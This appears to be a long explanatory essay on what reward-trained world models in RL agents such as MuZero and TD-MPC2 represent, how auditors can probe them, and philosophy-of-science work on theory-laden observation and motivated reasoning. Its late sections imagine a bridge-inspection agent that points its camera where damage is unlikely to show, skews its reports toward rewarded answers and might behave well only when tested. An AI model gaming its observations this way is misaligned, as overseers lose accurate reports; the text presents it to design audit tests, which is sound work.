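Value equivalence depends on a set of policies as well as a reward, so a model can also fail when the agent's behaviour changes but its goal doesn't. The best-known test case is MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level and also learned Atari video games. MuZero converts its observations into a latent state, a list of numbers inside its neural network, and predicts how each action would change that list. From each latent state it predicts the reward, the value and the move it is likely to choose. Training corrects only these three predictions, so a latent state doesn't have to match any future board or screen. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under mild assumptions, lowering MuZero's loss also lowers an upper bound on the model's error, as measured by proper value equivalence.

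In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured how close MuZero came to that standard. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, two simple control problems, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence earned. Even for the agent's own behaviour, the error grew with the length of the sequence. It was also larger for sequences the agent rarely chose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies the same agents learned later.

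MuZero normally plans by searching through possible moves, guided by its learned policy, which favours the moves it already tends to make. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The same unguided search worked with a perfect model. They conclude that the policy keeps the search in the region where the learned model is accurate. An agent like this can seem to understand its environment until it has to act in unfamiliar ways, which a new goal is likely to require.

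These results describe the original MuZero. Anand, Walker and colleagues had already extended it in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), adding training signals that don't depend on reward, such as reconstructing the image. These signals helped MuZero play new levels of games it had practised. They helped less when a simulated robot arm trained on 45 tasks faced new tasks with different reward functions, so a model can cope with a new layout and still be poorly prepared for a new goal.

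In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) later proved that a loss like MuZero's can favour a wrong model over a correct one when the model makes random predictions. In the repair example, suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 0, so that their values differ. In its simplest form, the loss draws one outcome from the model and one from the world, and squares the difference in value. If the model is correct, both produce A 90 per cent of the time, so they disagree in 18 per cent of draws, for an average loss of 0.18 × 100 = 18. A model that always predicts A disagrees with the world in only 10 per cent of draws, for an average loss of 10. Minimising this loss therefore selects the second model, which values the repair at 10 when the true value is 9.

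The loss here favours predicting the likelier outcome, whether or not it is the better one. Voelcker and colleagues remove this bias by subtracting the variance of the model's predictions, estimated from two or more samples. The variance is 9 for the accurate model and 0 for the other, so the corrected losses are 9 and 10, which favours the accurate model. MuZero's original model avoids the problem by making a single definite prediction. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can still get one-step values right in a random world. For the repair, it could predict one latent state worth 9, but that state would be neither A nor B, and it wouldn't contain the probabilities the agent might need for a new goal.

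### High reward from poor predictions

Newer agents show a similar gap between reward and prediction. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested two widely used agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, on simple simulated machines such as a cart that has to swing up a pole. They gave each model a recorded series of actions, had it predict the resulting latent states, and compared these with the latent states it computed from the actual observations. TD-MPC2's predictions ten steps ahead scored 97 per cent when it received the exact physical state of the cart and pole. The score fell to 30 per cent when the agent learned from images, yet it still solved the task.

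The researchers then removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that predict reward, value and actions, and planned with its predictions of future states alone. The image-trained agents' reward dropped sharply on the cart and on a pendulum, so the removed parts had been making up for a poor model. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward and prediction quality were not significantly correlated across tasks (−0.11).

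Models drop some information because it is hard to learn, not only because their goal is narrow. The models that learned from images were worst at representing velocity, even though swinging up a pole requires it. A third model, LeWM, which trains without any reward, also represented velocity much less accurately when it learned from images.

Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, proposes checking a model's predictions of chosen features as well as of reward. In five sizes of TD-MPC2 controlling a simulated running cheetah, the error in predicted reward stayed between 0.028 and 0.091, while the error on the wider set of features ranged from 0.28 to 2.62. The largest model had the worst feature predictions and earned a return of 0.9, compared with 91.5 for the best model. But this result covers only five models on one task, and the largest model did well on four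 other tasks. Vakalis also reports that the reward and value errors rank the models correctly once each is divided by the natural spread of the corresponding quantity, so a better-scaled version of the ordinary check would also have caught the failure.

Hu and Xu (2026) draw the opposite lesson about prediction in *VPFlow*. They trained a model on recorded behaviour to predict only how far each imagined state was from a goal, and did not train it to match the state that really followed. Any later state in a recording could serve as the goal. On 17 datasets that supplied the physical state, their planner succeeded 63.2 per cent of the time, compared with 32.9 per cent for the strongest comparable method without a world model. On 13 image datasets, the figures were 37.6 and 27.5 per cent. The planner succeeded less often when the model was also trained to predict states accurately.

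This is good evidence that planning doesn't require accurate state prediction, but it doesn't show that training on one narrow reward is enough. Hu and Xu's model had to predict values for many goals, and each goal that separates states in a new way rules out more wrong models. The goals were all places or arrangements to reach, so an agent that later had to reach one gently, or without passing through a certain room, might need distinctions that the model never had to learn.

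### How features get into a model

The remedy for a missing feature depends on why it is missing. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, separates reachability, admission and assignment. A feature is reachable if something in the training could identify it, and admitted if a simple probe (a small predictor trained on the finished model's internal state) can recover it. Assignment is which source the model takes the feature from when there are several.

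In the main experiment, a model similar to DreamerV3 learned from images that combined four hidden quantities with a large, irrelevant distractor. A linear predictor could recover the quantities from the images with an R² of about 0.85. (R² is the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.) The model learned to reconstruct the images, but what it kept was mostly about the distractor. When Vakalis also trained it to predict a single value computed from the four quantities, a probe recovered the four with an R² of only 0.10, compared with 0.765 when the model had to predict all four.

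The low figure is about what one would expect if the model had learned the single value and little else. The probe recovered that value with an R² of 0.487, and spreading this over four quantities gives about 0.12. Still, the two conditions differed in more than the number of targets, because the format of the targets and the part of the network that predicted them also changed. Vakalis therefore ran a cleaner test that varied only what Vakalis calls supervision rank, the number of independent predictions that training demands:

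supervision rank = rank(Uᵀ Σ U)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden quantities, and each column of U contains the weights that combine them into a target. For a bridge, the targets "cracks plus rust" and "cracks minus rust" normally have rank 2, because together they determine both quantities. "Cracks plus rust" and "twice cracks plus twice rust" have rank 1, because the second target adds no information to the first.

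As the rank rose from one to four, so did the number of independent directions that the probe could recover. Giving a single target more weight still produced only one, and shuffling the targets between examples removed the effect. The value head, the part of the model that predicts value, produced the same counts on average over three training runs. The R² for all four quantities together rose from 0.11 to 0.27, 0.47 and 0.55. A designer who worries that the bridge agent ignores rust therefore can't fix this by giving more weight to a score that leaves rust out.

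The rule is exact only for simple targets. Vakalis used weighted sums, and a reward that depends on the hidden quantities in a more complicated way might constrain several directions with one number. The rule also applies only to information the model doesn't get from another source. In another environment, all four quantities were clearly visible in every observation, so reconstruction already supplied the information the reward might have added. Models kept all four quantities whether they trained on reconstruction alone, with one value target, or with a full set. In every paired run, the model with one value target earned at least 90 per cent of the return earned by the model with the full set.

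One model kept a cue in memory that appeared only at the start of an episode, though the memory faded over time. In another environment, a model trained without reward learned a fixed property that couldn't be determined from any single frame, much as a person might judge friction by watching things slide.

But a model doesn't always represent a feature that it could compute from its input. Vakalis built an environment in which one hidden number affected only how successive frames were related. A simple calculation on the input recovered the number with an R² of 0.81, but probes found no sign of it in models trained to predict the next observation. Tracking the number would have improved their training loss by only about 0.3 per cent. When Vakalis made the number an explicit target, the model in one training run represented it with an R² of 0.78. In another run, the model memorised its training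 examples and represented the number only after a tenfold increase in the target's weight.

It was hard to predict which source a model would use to learn a feature. Vakalis gave a model two sources for the same feature, one visible in single frames and one spread over time, and predicted that it would rely on whichever source would raise the training loss more if removed. The model relied on the single frames in both versions of the experiment. Yet when Vakalis removed the single-frame source during training, the model learned the feature from the other source with an R² of 0.90. In a related set-up near the limit of what a model could learn, 9 of 20 training runs learned a feature and 11 didn't, although the data and design were identical. These results come from small models in artificial environments, but the last one is a reason to examine each trained model and not just its training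 recipe.

### Recovering a model from an agent with several goals

Training on more goals should leave fewer gaps, and two theoretical results make this precise. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any goal from a large set, including goals that consist of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence. For each one, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They prove that anyone who knows its policy can work out every transition probability *P* with an error of at most

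√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a true probability of 0.9, with *n* at 51 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.063, so this agent can't have mistaken 0.9 for 0.1. The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and the agent's action shows which one is more achievable. The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state of a finite environment. The error bound also allows large relative errors about rare events. Richens and colleagues show that the policy of an agent concerned only with the next outcome need not contain a world model.

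Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, recover the model from an agent's Q-values. A Q-value is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes a certain action in a certain state and follows its policy afterwards. Q-learning, a standard training method, adjusts the Q-values until they fit the environment. P-learning, the new method, holds the Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate model until it fits them. For each goal *g*, the model has to satisfy

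Q_g(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r_g(s′) + γ V_g(s′) ]

where V_g is the value function for that goal and the sum runs over all possible next states. Each goal contributes one equation about the unknown probabilities. In the repair example, a goal that values A and B equally gives 10 = 10 P(A) + 10 P(B), which is true whatever the probabilities are. A goal that values only A gives 9 = 10 P(A), so P(A) must be 0.9.

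In a finite deterministic environment, the Q-values for one goal are enough to recover the model for almost any reward function, because each state then has its own value and the Q-value identifies which state comes next. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite random environment, as many goals as there are states are enough for almost any set of rewards. If each action can lead to only *N* known states, *N* − 1 goals are enough. Extra policies can't generally replace extra goals, because with four or more states, some environments can't be recovered from the Q-values for a single reward, even with every policy and discount factor.

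The experiments needed fewer goals than the theory for continuous environments requires. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the tip of a two-jointed arm to four positions. The agents' Q-values were rough, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the model recovered from them had an error of only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside this model did almost as well as the best possible policies on goals the agents had never trained on, including reaching a particular velocity. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also contained more accurate models (rank correlation −0.98 between return and model error).

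This need not contradict the finding that reward and prediction were unrelated in TD-MPC2, because that finding compared tasks for one agent, while this one compared agents on the same task. Letcher and colleagues' agents also received the arm's angles and velocities directly, so they didn't have to learn these features from images. Velocity is relevant to the goals here because the arm's next position depends on it. A feature that affected none of the training goals, like the colour of the cars, would not affect the Q-values, so P-learning could not recover it. The method also requires access to Q-values, and nobody has yet shown that it works in very large environments or when part of the state is hidden.

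### Probing for features that other goals would need

An auditor can test for these gaps before anyone changes the goal. She starts by listing the goals the agent might have to serve later and the features each one requires. If the reward is only a stand-in for what the designers want, the list should include their real goal. For a bridge agent trained on visible cracks, she would first check whether the model represents hidden damage.

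She then trains a small probe to predict hidden damage from the model's internal state and tries it on new bridges. For this she needs bridges whose hidden damage she knows about, perhaps from ultrasonic inspections. She keeps the model frozen, since further training could add the feature she is looking for. To check the test itself, she also trains a probe on shuffled labels, which should fail, and one for a feature the model certainly represents, which should succeed. If either probe does otherwise, the test may be faulty.

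| What the auditor finds | Likely reason | What the designers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Even the raw observations don't predict hidden damage | The feature is unreachable | Add a sensor or labelled examples |
| The observations predict it, but the model's state doesn't | Training didn't admit it | Make it a separate prediction target |
| The state contains it, but forecasts of it go wrong | The model changes it incorrectly over time | Train and test on forecasts several steps ahead |
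| Some training runs contain it and others don't | Chance in training | Probe every model before use |

A simple probe can miss information that the model stores in a complicated form, so if it fails, the auditor should try a stronger one. A successful probe doesn't show that the agent uses the feature in planning. The auditor can test whether it does by changing the rewards in a simulation. In the repair example, she would set the worth of B to 0, have the agent recalculate the value of a repair from its model, and compare the answer with the average over real repairs, which is 9.

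## Checking that observations can still contradict the agent

A bridge agent may be able to represent hidden damage and still keep believing a damaged bridge is sound, because nothing it observes could show otherwise. Philosophers of science have long had a similar worry about scientists, who need theories to make observations and may rely on the same theories they want to test. If relying on a theory always made observations agree with it, no experiment could count against it.

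### Where theory gets into an observation

In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem imagined a laboratory visitor who finds a physicist watching a spot of light swing back and forth, reflected from a mirror on an iron bar. The physicist tells him that he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. The visitor can see the spot just as well, but needs a theory of electricity to infer the resistance from it. Here theory affects what the report means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, revised January 2026) gives a medical example. An investigator examining a feverish patient might report red spots, measles symptoms or measles, depending on the rules she has learned for using those words.

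Norwood Russell Hanson, whose *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) made the term "theory-laden" famous, thought that theory also affects perception. He imagined Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn. Brahe, who believed that the sun circles the earth, sees the sun rise, while Kepler sees the earth turn towards it. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn supported a similar view with an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards with the wrong colours, such as a black four of hearts. People reported seeing normal cards until they had looked several times. But Siegel and Silins, in *Theory Dependence and Observation*, point out that such reports don't show how the cards looked to people, because expectation may have changed only what they believed about the cards.

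Theory can also direct attention. Kuhn suggested that a follower of Aristotle who studied a pendulum would have measured the weight of the stone, its height and the time it took to come to rest, whereas Galileo measured the radius, the angle and the time per swing. Brewer and Lambert give a more recent case in *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation*. In 1978 the astronomer James Christy noticed a fuzzy patch, later identified as the moon Charon, beside Pluto in some photographs. He went back to older pictures, many of which he had already examined closely to calculate Pluto's orbit, and now saw that the patch moved around the planet.

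Finally, theory affects which data scientists produce and keep. The physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged drops of oil. In April 1912 he wrote "Publish" beside his data for one drop, then calculated a charge that didn't fit his other results and wrote "Won't work". He left the drop out and never published a reason.

Some of these effects are much easier to undo than others. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier disagreed completely about what happens when things burn, but they used the same test on samples of gas and recorded the same water levels, so either could reinterpret the other's results. Christy could correct his oversight because the photographs still existed. But nobody can recover a measurement that was never taken, so a mistaken theory is most dangerous when it influences what gets recorded.

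### Fodor and Churchland on whether beliefs reach into perception

If beliefs could change how everything looks, keeping good records would not help much. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *Observation Reconsidered* (1984) that beliefs can't do this. His main evidence is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. People who have measured the lines and know they are equal still see one as longer.

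Fodor accepts that perception is a kind of inference. Many scenes could produce the same image on the retina, so the visual system has to settle on one using background assumptions, such as those about corners and distances. But he argues that the system is encapsulated, meaning that it can draw on only a small, fixed stock of assumptions and not on everything the person knows. He distinguishes how things look from what the observer ends up believing, which does depend on everything she knows. Two scientists with rival theories can therefore see the same reading on a dial, and one of them can see that the prediction she favoured has failed.

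Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, replied that an assumption isn't neutral just because everyone is born with it. If all human visual systems make the same mistake, the result is "a universal dogmatism". He also denied that perception is encapsulated. People can switch at will between the two ways of seeing an ambiguous figure, such as the duck-rabbit drawing. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down adjust in about a week, and trained musicians hear chords that others miss.

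In *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"* (1988), Fodor answered that he had never promised that observations would be true. The built-in assumptions concern matters such as the geometry of images, and few scientific disputes depend on those. He thought people adapt to inverting lenses because growing bodies must constantly recalibrate the link between eye and hand, and subjects who were wheeled about passively hardly adapted at all. Musicians may have learned new labels for what they hear. People flip the duck-rabbit by moving their eyes to a different part of the drawing. Believing that it is a duck doesn't help, and wanting to see a duck doesn't help much. Fodor compares this to someone who claims to control his heart rate at will but does it by touching his toes a hundred times. He concedes, however, that attention is "a wild card" in his account.

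The experiments that Brewer and Lambert review suggest that Fodor was right about the illusion but too confident about encapsulation. In a 1961 study, people who had just seen a series of animal pictures were much more likely to see a rat in a drawing that could be either a rat or a man, although the series contained no rats. In a 1981 study, students watched an iron ball and a plastic ball fall, and those who expected the iron ball to fall faster were more likely to report that it had. The second study measured only reports, so it has the same weakness as the playing-card experiment. In the cases they review, theory had a strong effect only when the evidence was ambiguous or faint, or the judgement was difficult. Brewer and Lambert doubt that any theory could make a scientist misread a needle that points to 10 on a clear dial.

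Even strong expectations can fail to shape a difficult observation. Siegel and Silins describe astronomers who prepared to watch Venus cross the sun in 1874 by training hard on models to see the "black drop", a distortion in which the planet's image seems to stretch. Most of them didn't see it during the actual crossing.

Both philosophers could agree that theory has little influence on how clear readings are interpreted, and for someone who designs agents, this matters more than their dispute. But Churchland's remark about shared prejudice applies more strongly to machines than to people. Ten bridge agents that run the same image-recognition network have the same built-in assumptions, so their agreement that a bridge looks sound may be little better as evidence than one agent's judgment.

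### Kosso's independence criterion

Most philosophers of science have given up looking for observations that are free of theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many now think that evidence is useful partly because of the theory in it. A doctor can learn nothing about a patient from a number in a notebook unless she assumes that it came from a thermometer and that thermometers respond to temperature. If those assumptions are correct, they seem to do no harm.

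In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Observation* (1998), Peter Kosso describes the worry that testing is circular, because a theory will always pass its tests if people use it to select and interpret the evidence. He replies that an observation may depend on some theory without depending on the one it tests. For example, a doctor who uses a thermometer to test a theory of malaria relies on a theory about how mercury expands, which would be just as credible if her theory of malaria were false.

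Kosso's criterion is a good rule, but an observation can break it and still be a fair test. Millikan designed his experiment on the assumption that electric charge comes in equal units, which was also one of the things the experiment tested. The assumption helped him decide what to measure, but as the philosopher James Woodward points out, the measurements could still have shown that there was no single unit. Millikan also dropped an inconvenient result, which can undermine a test because a scientist who removes every result that disagrees with a theory will always confirm it.

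Sometimes no independent theory is available. Physicists who detect gravitational waves from colliding black holes use models based on general relativity to pick the signal out of the noise, and other tests of the theory in such extreme conditions are scarce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of their safeguards. The physicists subtract the modelled signal and check that what remains looks like ordinary noise. They also estimate the properties of the black holes separately from the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal, and check that the estimates agree. Either check could produce evidence against general relativity, even though the physicists assumed it at the start. An agent that uses its world model to clean up its sensor readings could run the same checks on the data it discards.

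### N-rays

In 1903, the French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered a new form of radiation, which he called N-rays. To detect them, an observer judged whether a small electric spark had become slightly stronger. According to Brewer and Lambert, about 100 scientists soon published more than 300 papers on the properties of N-rays. Then the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and disturbed the apparatus so that no N-rays should have reached the detector, but Blondlot's observers still reported detecting them.

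Applying Kosso's criterion means listing the claims that supported the report "the spark grew stronger, so N-rays are present". One was that N-rays strengthen sparks, which belongs to the theory under test. Relying on it was no more suspicious than Millikan's assumption about charge, since an observer could still have seen no change in the spark. The other was that a trained observer can judge small changes in a spark, which doesn't concern N-rays. Judged by these claims alone, the observation seems to have had enough independent support.

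In practice it didn't, because the observers knew when N-rays were supposed to be present and what the theory predicted they would see. The change they had to judge was so slight that their expectations could determine what they reported. The criterion therefore has to cover everything that influences the report, including what the observer knows as well as the theories a scientist would cite to defend it.

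Wood's test showed how strong the reports were as evidence, which depends on their likelihood ratio. Suppose observers report a stronger spark 90 per cent of the time when the apparatus is working. If they would do so only 10 per cent of the time without N-rays, the ratio is 9 and each report is good evidence. If they would also do so 90 per cent of the time without N-rays, the ratio is 1 and the reports are not evidence, however many there are. The observers had assumed that they would seldom report a stronger spark without N-rays. Wood tested this assumption by checking what they reported when the N-rays should have been absent but they still expected them.

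His test used Blondlot's own account of when N-rays should be absent, so it didn't need a theory that everyone accepted. The physicist James Chadwick later ran a similar test in a laboratory where assistants watched a screen for faint flashes from charged particles. Without telling them, he alternated normal conditions with conditions in which no particle could hit the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both, which discredited the laboratory's data.

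### Do wants change what people see?

Blondlot's observers expected to see N-rays, and presumably they also wanted to. The two are hard to separate in a case like this, but they matter differently to a designer. Expectation often helps, because what an observer has learned is usually a reasonable guide to what she will see next, whereas what she wants to see gives her no information about it.

In 2006, the psychologists Emily Balcetis and David Dunning tried to isolate the effect of desire on what people see. They told people that they would get a pleasant or an unpleasant food depending on whether a picture showed a farm animal or a sea creature, and then showed them a picture that could be seen as either a donkey or a seal. Most people reported the animal that would get them the pleasant food. Balcetis and Dunning took this as evidence that desires affect perception, an effect called motivated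 perception.

Critics objected that the participants might have seen the same thing and reported it differently. In 2016 Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed many claims that beliefs, desires and other mental states change perception, and argued that none of them held up. They said common flaws in the experiments included confusing what people saw with what they concluded, letting participants guess which answer was wanted, and overlooking shifts in attention. The criticism didn't end the debate, because Balcetis and Dunning had tried to meet the first objection with less direct measures, including eye tracking and a word-recognition task.

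Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, ran four experiments to distinguish what people see from what they report and where they look. In the first, 60 people searched for digits hidden in visual noise on two discs, one above the other. They knew that one disc usually held high digits and the other low ones. Participants earned a digit's value in points for reporting it correctly, earned 5 points for correctly reporting "no digit", and lost 5 for any mistake. This scoring gave them reason to hope for a digit on the high-value disc.

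Participants told digits from noise slightly better on the high-value disc. Their sensitivity, on a scale where 0 means guessing, was 0.63 compared with 0.45 on the other disc, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Their eyes also landed 0.3 degrees closer to the high-value disc on average. When the researchers accounted for where each person looked, the difference in sensitivity disappeared.

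Participants were also readier to answer "present" for the high-value disc. This bias doesn't require any error about the digits. If *p* is the probability that a digit worth 7 is there, "present" has the higher expected score when

7p − 5(1 − p) > 5(1 − p) − 5p

which is true whenever *p* is above 0.45. For a digit worth 3, *p* has to be above 0.56. A person with perfectly accurate beliefs would therefore say "present" more readily for the high-value disc, just as the bridge agent's threshold for a repair depends on what the repair costs.

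The second experiment used eye movements to measure perception without relying on people's reports. Twenty people followed two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and said which had moved faster. The eyes tend to follow a dot at the speed it seems to have, and when no answer earned a special reward, eye speed and reports agreed closely (correlation 0.95). The researchers then paid more for one correct answer than for the other, for example 10 cents for correctly choosing the first dot and 1 cent for correctly choosing the second. If the reward changed how fast the dots seemed to move, eye speed should have changed too.

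On an index where 0 means no bias, the reports scored 1.75 and the eye movements 0.04. The reports are again what a sensible person would give when unsure, since someone who thinks the well-paid answer has only a 20 per cent chance of being right can still expect 2 cents from it and 0.8 cents from the other. The eye-movement result is less certain than it looks, because it comes from 20 people who differed a good deal. The published figures give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.9 to 1.0, so they don't rule out a perceptual bias about half as large as the bias in the reports. Wolf and colleagues also acknowledge that eye movements and perceived motion sometimes don't match.

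The other two experiments offered no reward for either answer and tested whether gaze could explain earlier results with ambiguous pictures. In the third experiment, 16 people looked freely at blends of a face and a house, and at four classic figures that included the seal-donkey. They pressed a button whenever the picture seemed to change. Their gaze usually shifted before the press, by about 330 milliseconds for the blends and 280 for the seal-donkey. But pressing a button takes time, so the picture may have seemed to change before their eyes moved. When the researchers asked people to see one version or the other, without mentioning eye movements, people looked in different places for each. These places were 2.9 degrees apart for the blends and 6.2 degrees apart for the seal-donkey.

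The fourth experiment tested whether where people look affects what they see, by telling 24 people where to look. Across the four figures, people tended to see the version that matched the spot they were looking at. In the blends of a face and a house, the face had to make up 49 per cent of the picture to seem as strong as the house when people looked at part of the house, but only 43 per cent when they looked between the eyes. Taken separately, the effect was significant for three of the four figures, but not for the seal-donkey, the figure from Balcetis and Dunning's study.

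Wolf and colleagues conclude that motivation changes where people look and what they report, but not how the brain interprets what reaches the eye. This is probably the best reading of the evidence so far, and it supports Fodor's remark about the duck-rabbit. But no single experiment showed that reward shifts gaze and that this shift makes people see the favoured version of an ambiguous picture. Reward shifted gaze in the first experiment, and gaze changed what people saw in the fourth. It is plausible, but not yet shown, that these two effects together explain the original seal-donkey result.

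### When the agent points its own sensors

The experiments on gaze suggest that preventing an agent's reward from training the part that interprets images isn't enough to protect its observations. The agent would then have something like Fodor's encapsulated perception, but the reward may still train the part that decides where to point the camera.

Suppose the bridge agent is 70 per cent confident that its bridge is sound, and can photograph either the deck or the joints. A sound bridge never shows a crack. A damaged one shows a crack in 5 per cent of photographs of the deck and 60 per cent of photographs of the joints. If the agent wants the bridge to be sound, it should photograph the joints. That photograph has an 18 per cent chance of showing a crack. The agent would then order a repair worth 0.5, whereas without the photograph it would have left the damaged bridge alone and received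 nothing. The photograph is therefore worth 0.09, compared with 0.0075 for a photograph of the deck.

An agent whose reward depends on crack-free photographs has the opposite preference. It gets a clean picture 98.5 per cent of the time from the deck and 82 per cent of the time from the joints. It can interpret every photograph correctly and still learn almost nothing about the bridge. (The tendency to collect evidence that favours a preferred answer also appears in people.)

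The agent should account for its own choice of what to photograph when it updates its beliefs. After a clean photograph of the joints, its confidence that the bridge is sound should rise from 0.70 to 0.85. After a clean photograph of the deck, it should rise only to 0.71. An agent that treats all clean photographs alike will be too confident, even if it sees and calculates correctly. Its world model therefore has to include where the camera was pointing and how likely that view was to reveal damage. Even with the correct confidence of 0.71, an agent that photographs only the deck will never find the crack.

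Before trusting good observations, an auditor should ask how likely they were to show damage if there had been any. She should also ask how likely the rule for when to record was to capture that damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a researcher who studied orgasm in female stumptail macaques and used the male's heart rate as the signal to start recording. Most of these orgasms happened during sex between females, so his equipment missed them. He knew this, but was interested only in the ones he considered important. A bridge agent that stores strain gauge readings only after its camera has seen a crack would similarly miss damage the camera can't see, and no later analysis of its records could correct this.

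The experiments also suggest three tests for an agent. In the first, the auditor chooses where to point the sensors, either at random or from a list the agent can't influence, and compares the results with those from the places the agent chose. If the auditor's photographs show damage much more often than the agent's photographs of similar bridges, the agent has been looking in the wrong places.

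The second copies Wood and Chadwick. The auditor covers a sensor, or replays old footage of a different bridge, without letting the agent know. If its reports stay the same, they come from its expectations and not from the sensor. The agent must have no other way of telling that something has changed, or it may behave well only during the test. (Blind analysis, in which scientists hide a result from themselves until they have fixed their method, relies on the same kind of ignorance.)

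The third compares what the agent perceives with what it reports, as the eye movements did for people. The auditor could train a probe to read the agent's estimate of the damage to the bridge from its internal state. She should first check that the probe and the reports agree when no answer is rewarded more than another, and then make one answer more rewarding while keeping the images the same. If only the reports change, the reward has affected what the agent is willing to report. If the probe's reading changes too, the reward has affected the agent's estimate of the damage.

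## Testing whether preferences bend beliefs

Psychologists have spent decades testing whether wanting something to be true changes what people believe. Most later work starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), which describes how this might happen. On this account, someone who wants to reach a conclusion searches her memory for facts and rules that support it, and accepts it only if she finds enough to persuade a neutral observer. A student who hopes to do well at university may recall more of her successes than her failures, and may work out a theory of why her personality suits academic work. She feels objective because each step looks reasonable, and she doesn't notice that a different wish would have led her to recall different memories. If the evidence against the conclusion she wants is strong enough, the search fails and she accepts the unwelcome one.

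Kunda contrasts such "directional" goals with the goal of being accurate, which leads people to use the facts and methods they think most appropriate. In several experiments Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions, but only if they were told about this before they saw the evidence. In one study, however, people who expected to justify themselves were more influenced by irrelevant details about a person when making predictions.

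### Why disagreement proves little

Kunda's account is hard to test because people can reach self-serving conclusions without any bias. Critics made this point in the 1970s. For example, a student who has always done well might fail an exam and blame the exam. She may be protecting her self-image, but given her record, a bad exam may also be the more likely explanation. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still lists this problem among the field's basic open questions.

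Two people who move further apart after reading the same news may have started with different priors or may trust different sources. It can even be correct to put more trust in sources that agree with one's existing beliefs. Suppose a voter is 80 per cent confident that crime has fallen, and reads a report from an unfamiliar source. She thinks the source is equally likely to always tell the truth or to pick its answer by tossing a coin. Under Bayes' rule, her confidence that the source is truthful should rise from 50 to 62 per cent if the report says crime fell, and drop to 29 per cent if it says crime rose. A voter who starts out 80 per cent confident that crime has risen should do the reverse. Both may look like partisans who trust only the news that suits them, but their updates are correct and don't depend on which answer they would prefer.

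Researchers have found ways around this. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, gave people a stake in which urn a ball came from, a question they had no earlier opinion about, and varied the stake while keeping the evidence the same. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, used people's existing political opinions but sent them messages from which an unbiased reasoner would learn nothing.

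### Messages that should change nothing

Thaler asked roughly 1,000 Americans factual questions, such as what the US murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. For each question they gave their median, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants didn't know which source had sent it, and they earned more if they accurately judged the probability that it came from True News.

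Asking for the median removes the problem with the two voters. Someone who has given her median thinks that True News has a 50 per cent chance of sending "higher", and that Fake News has a 50 per cent chance too. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the message gives her no information about its source. Thaler represents motivated reasoning by adding a term to Bayes' rule:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + φM

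M is positive if the person would like the message to be true and negative if she wouldn't, and φ determines how much this preference affects her. Since the logarithm of 1 is 0, only the last term can make her trust a welcome message more than an unwelcome one. Someone who underreacts to all evidence, or who clings to her prior, would trust both equally.

On nine political topics, participants thought messages that suited their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The gap was statistically significant for eight of the nine. Trust in messages about neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Participants also put more trust in messages that said they had done better in the experiment than they had thought. The main results held when Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants.

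The gap is roughly what would result if people multiplied their odds by 1.2 after a welcome message and divided them by 1.2 after an unwelcome one. By comparison, the bridge agent that took the square root of the likelihood ratio changed its odds by a factor of 2. But even a modest bias can preserve existing errors. On the political topics, people trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News. Fake News always told them to move further from the truth, and someone whose guess is already too high probably wants the answer to be high.

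Thaler tested several other explanations. One was that some people gave a number other than their median, but the results were similar for those whose guess lay exactly halfway between their upper and lower bounds. Another was that some people rated the news to support their party rather than to report what they believed. But half the participants could revise their guesses, again with money at stake, and they moved toward welcome messages more often than unwelcome ones.

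People may instead have guessed hastily at first, then drifted towards their party's view when they saw the question again. Thaler found that they spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages (14.6 and 14.8 seconds), but this doesn't show what they were thinking about. If they were recalling facts that favoured their party, Kunda would still call that motivated reasoning.

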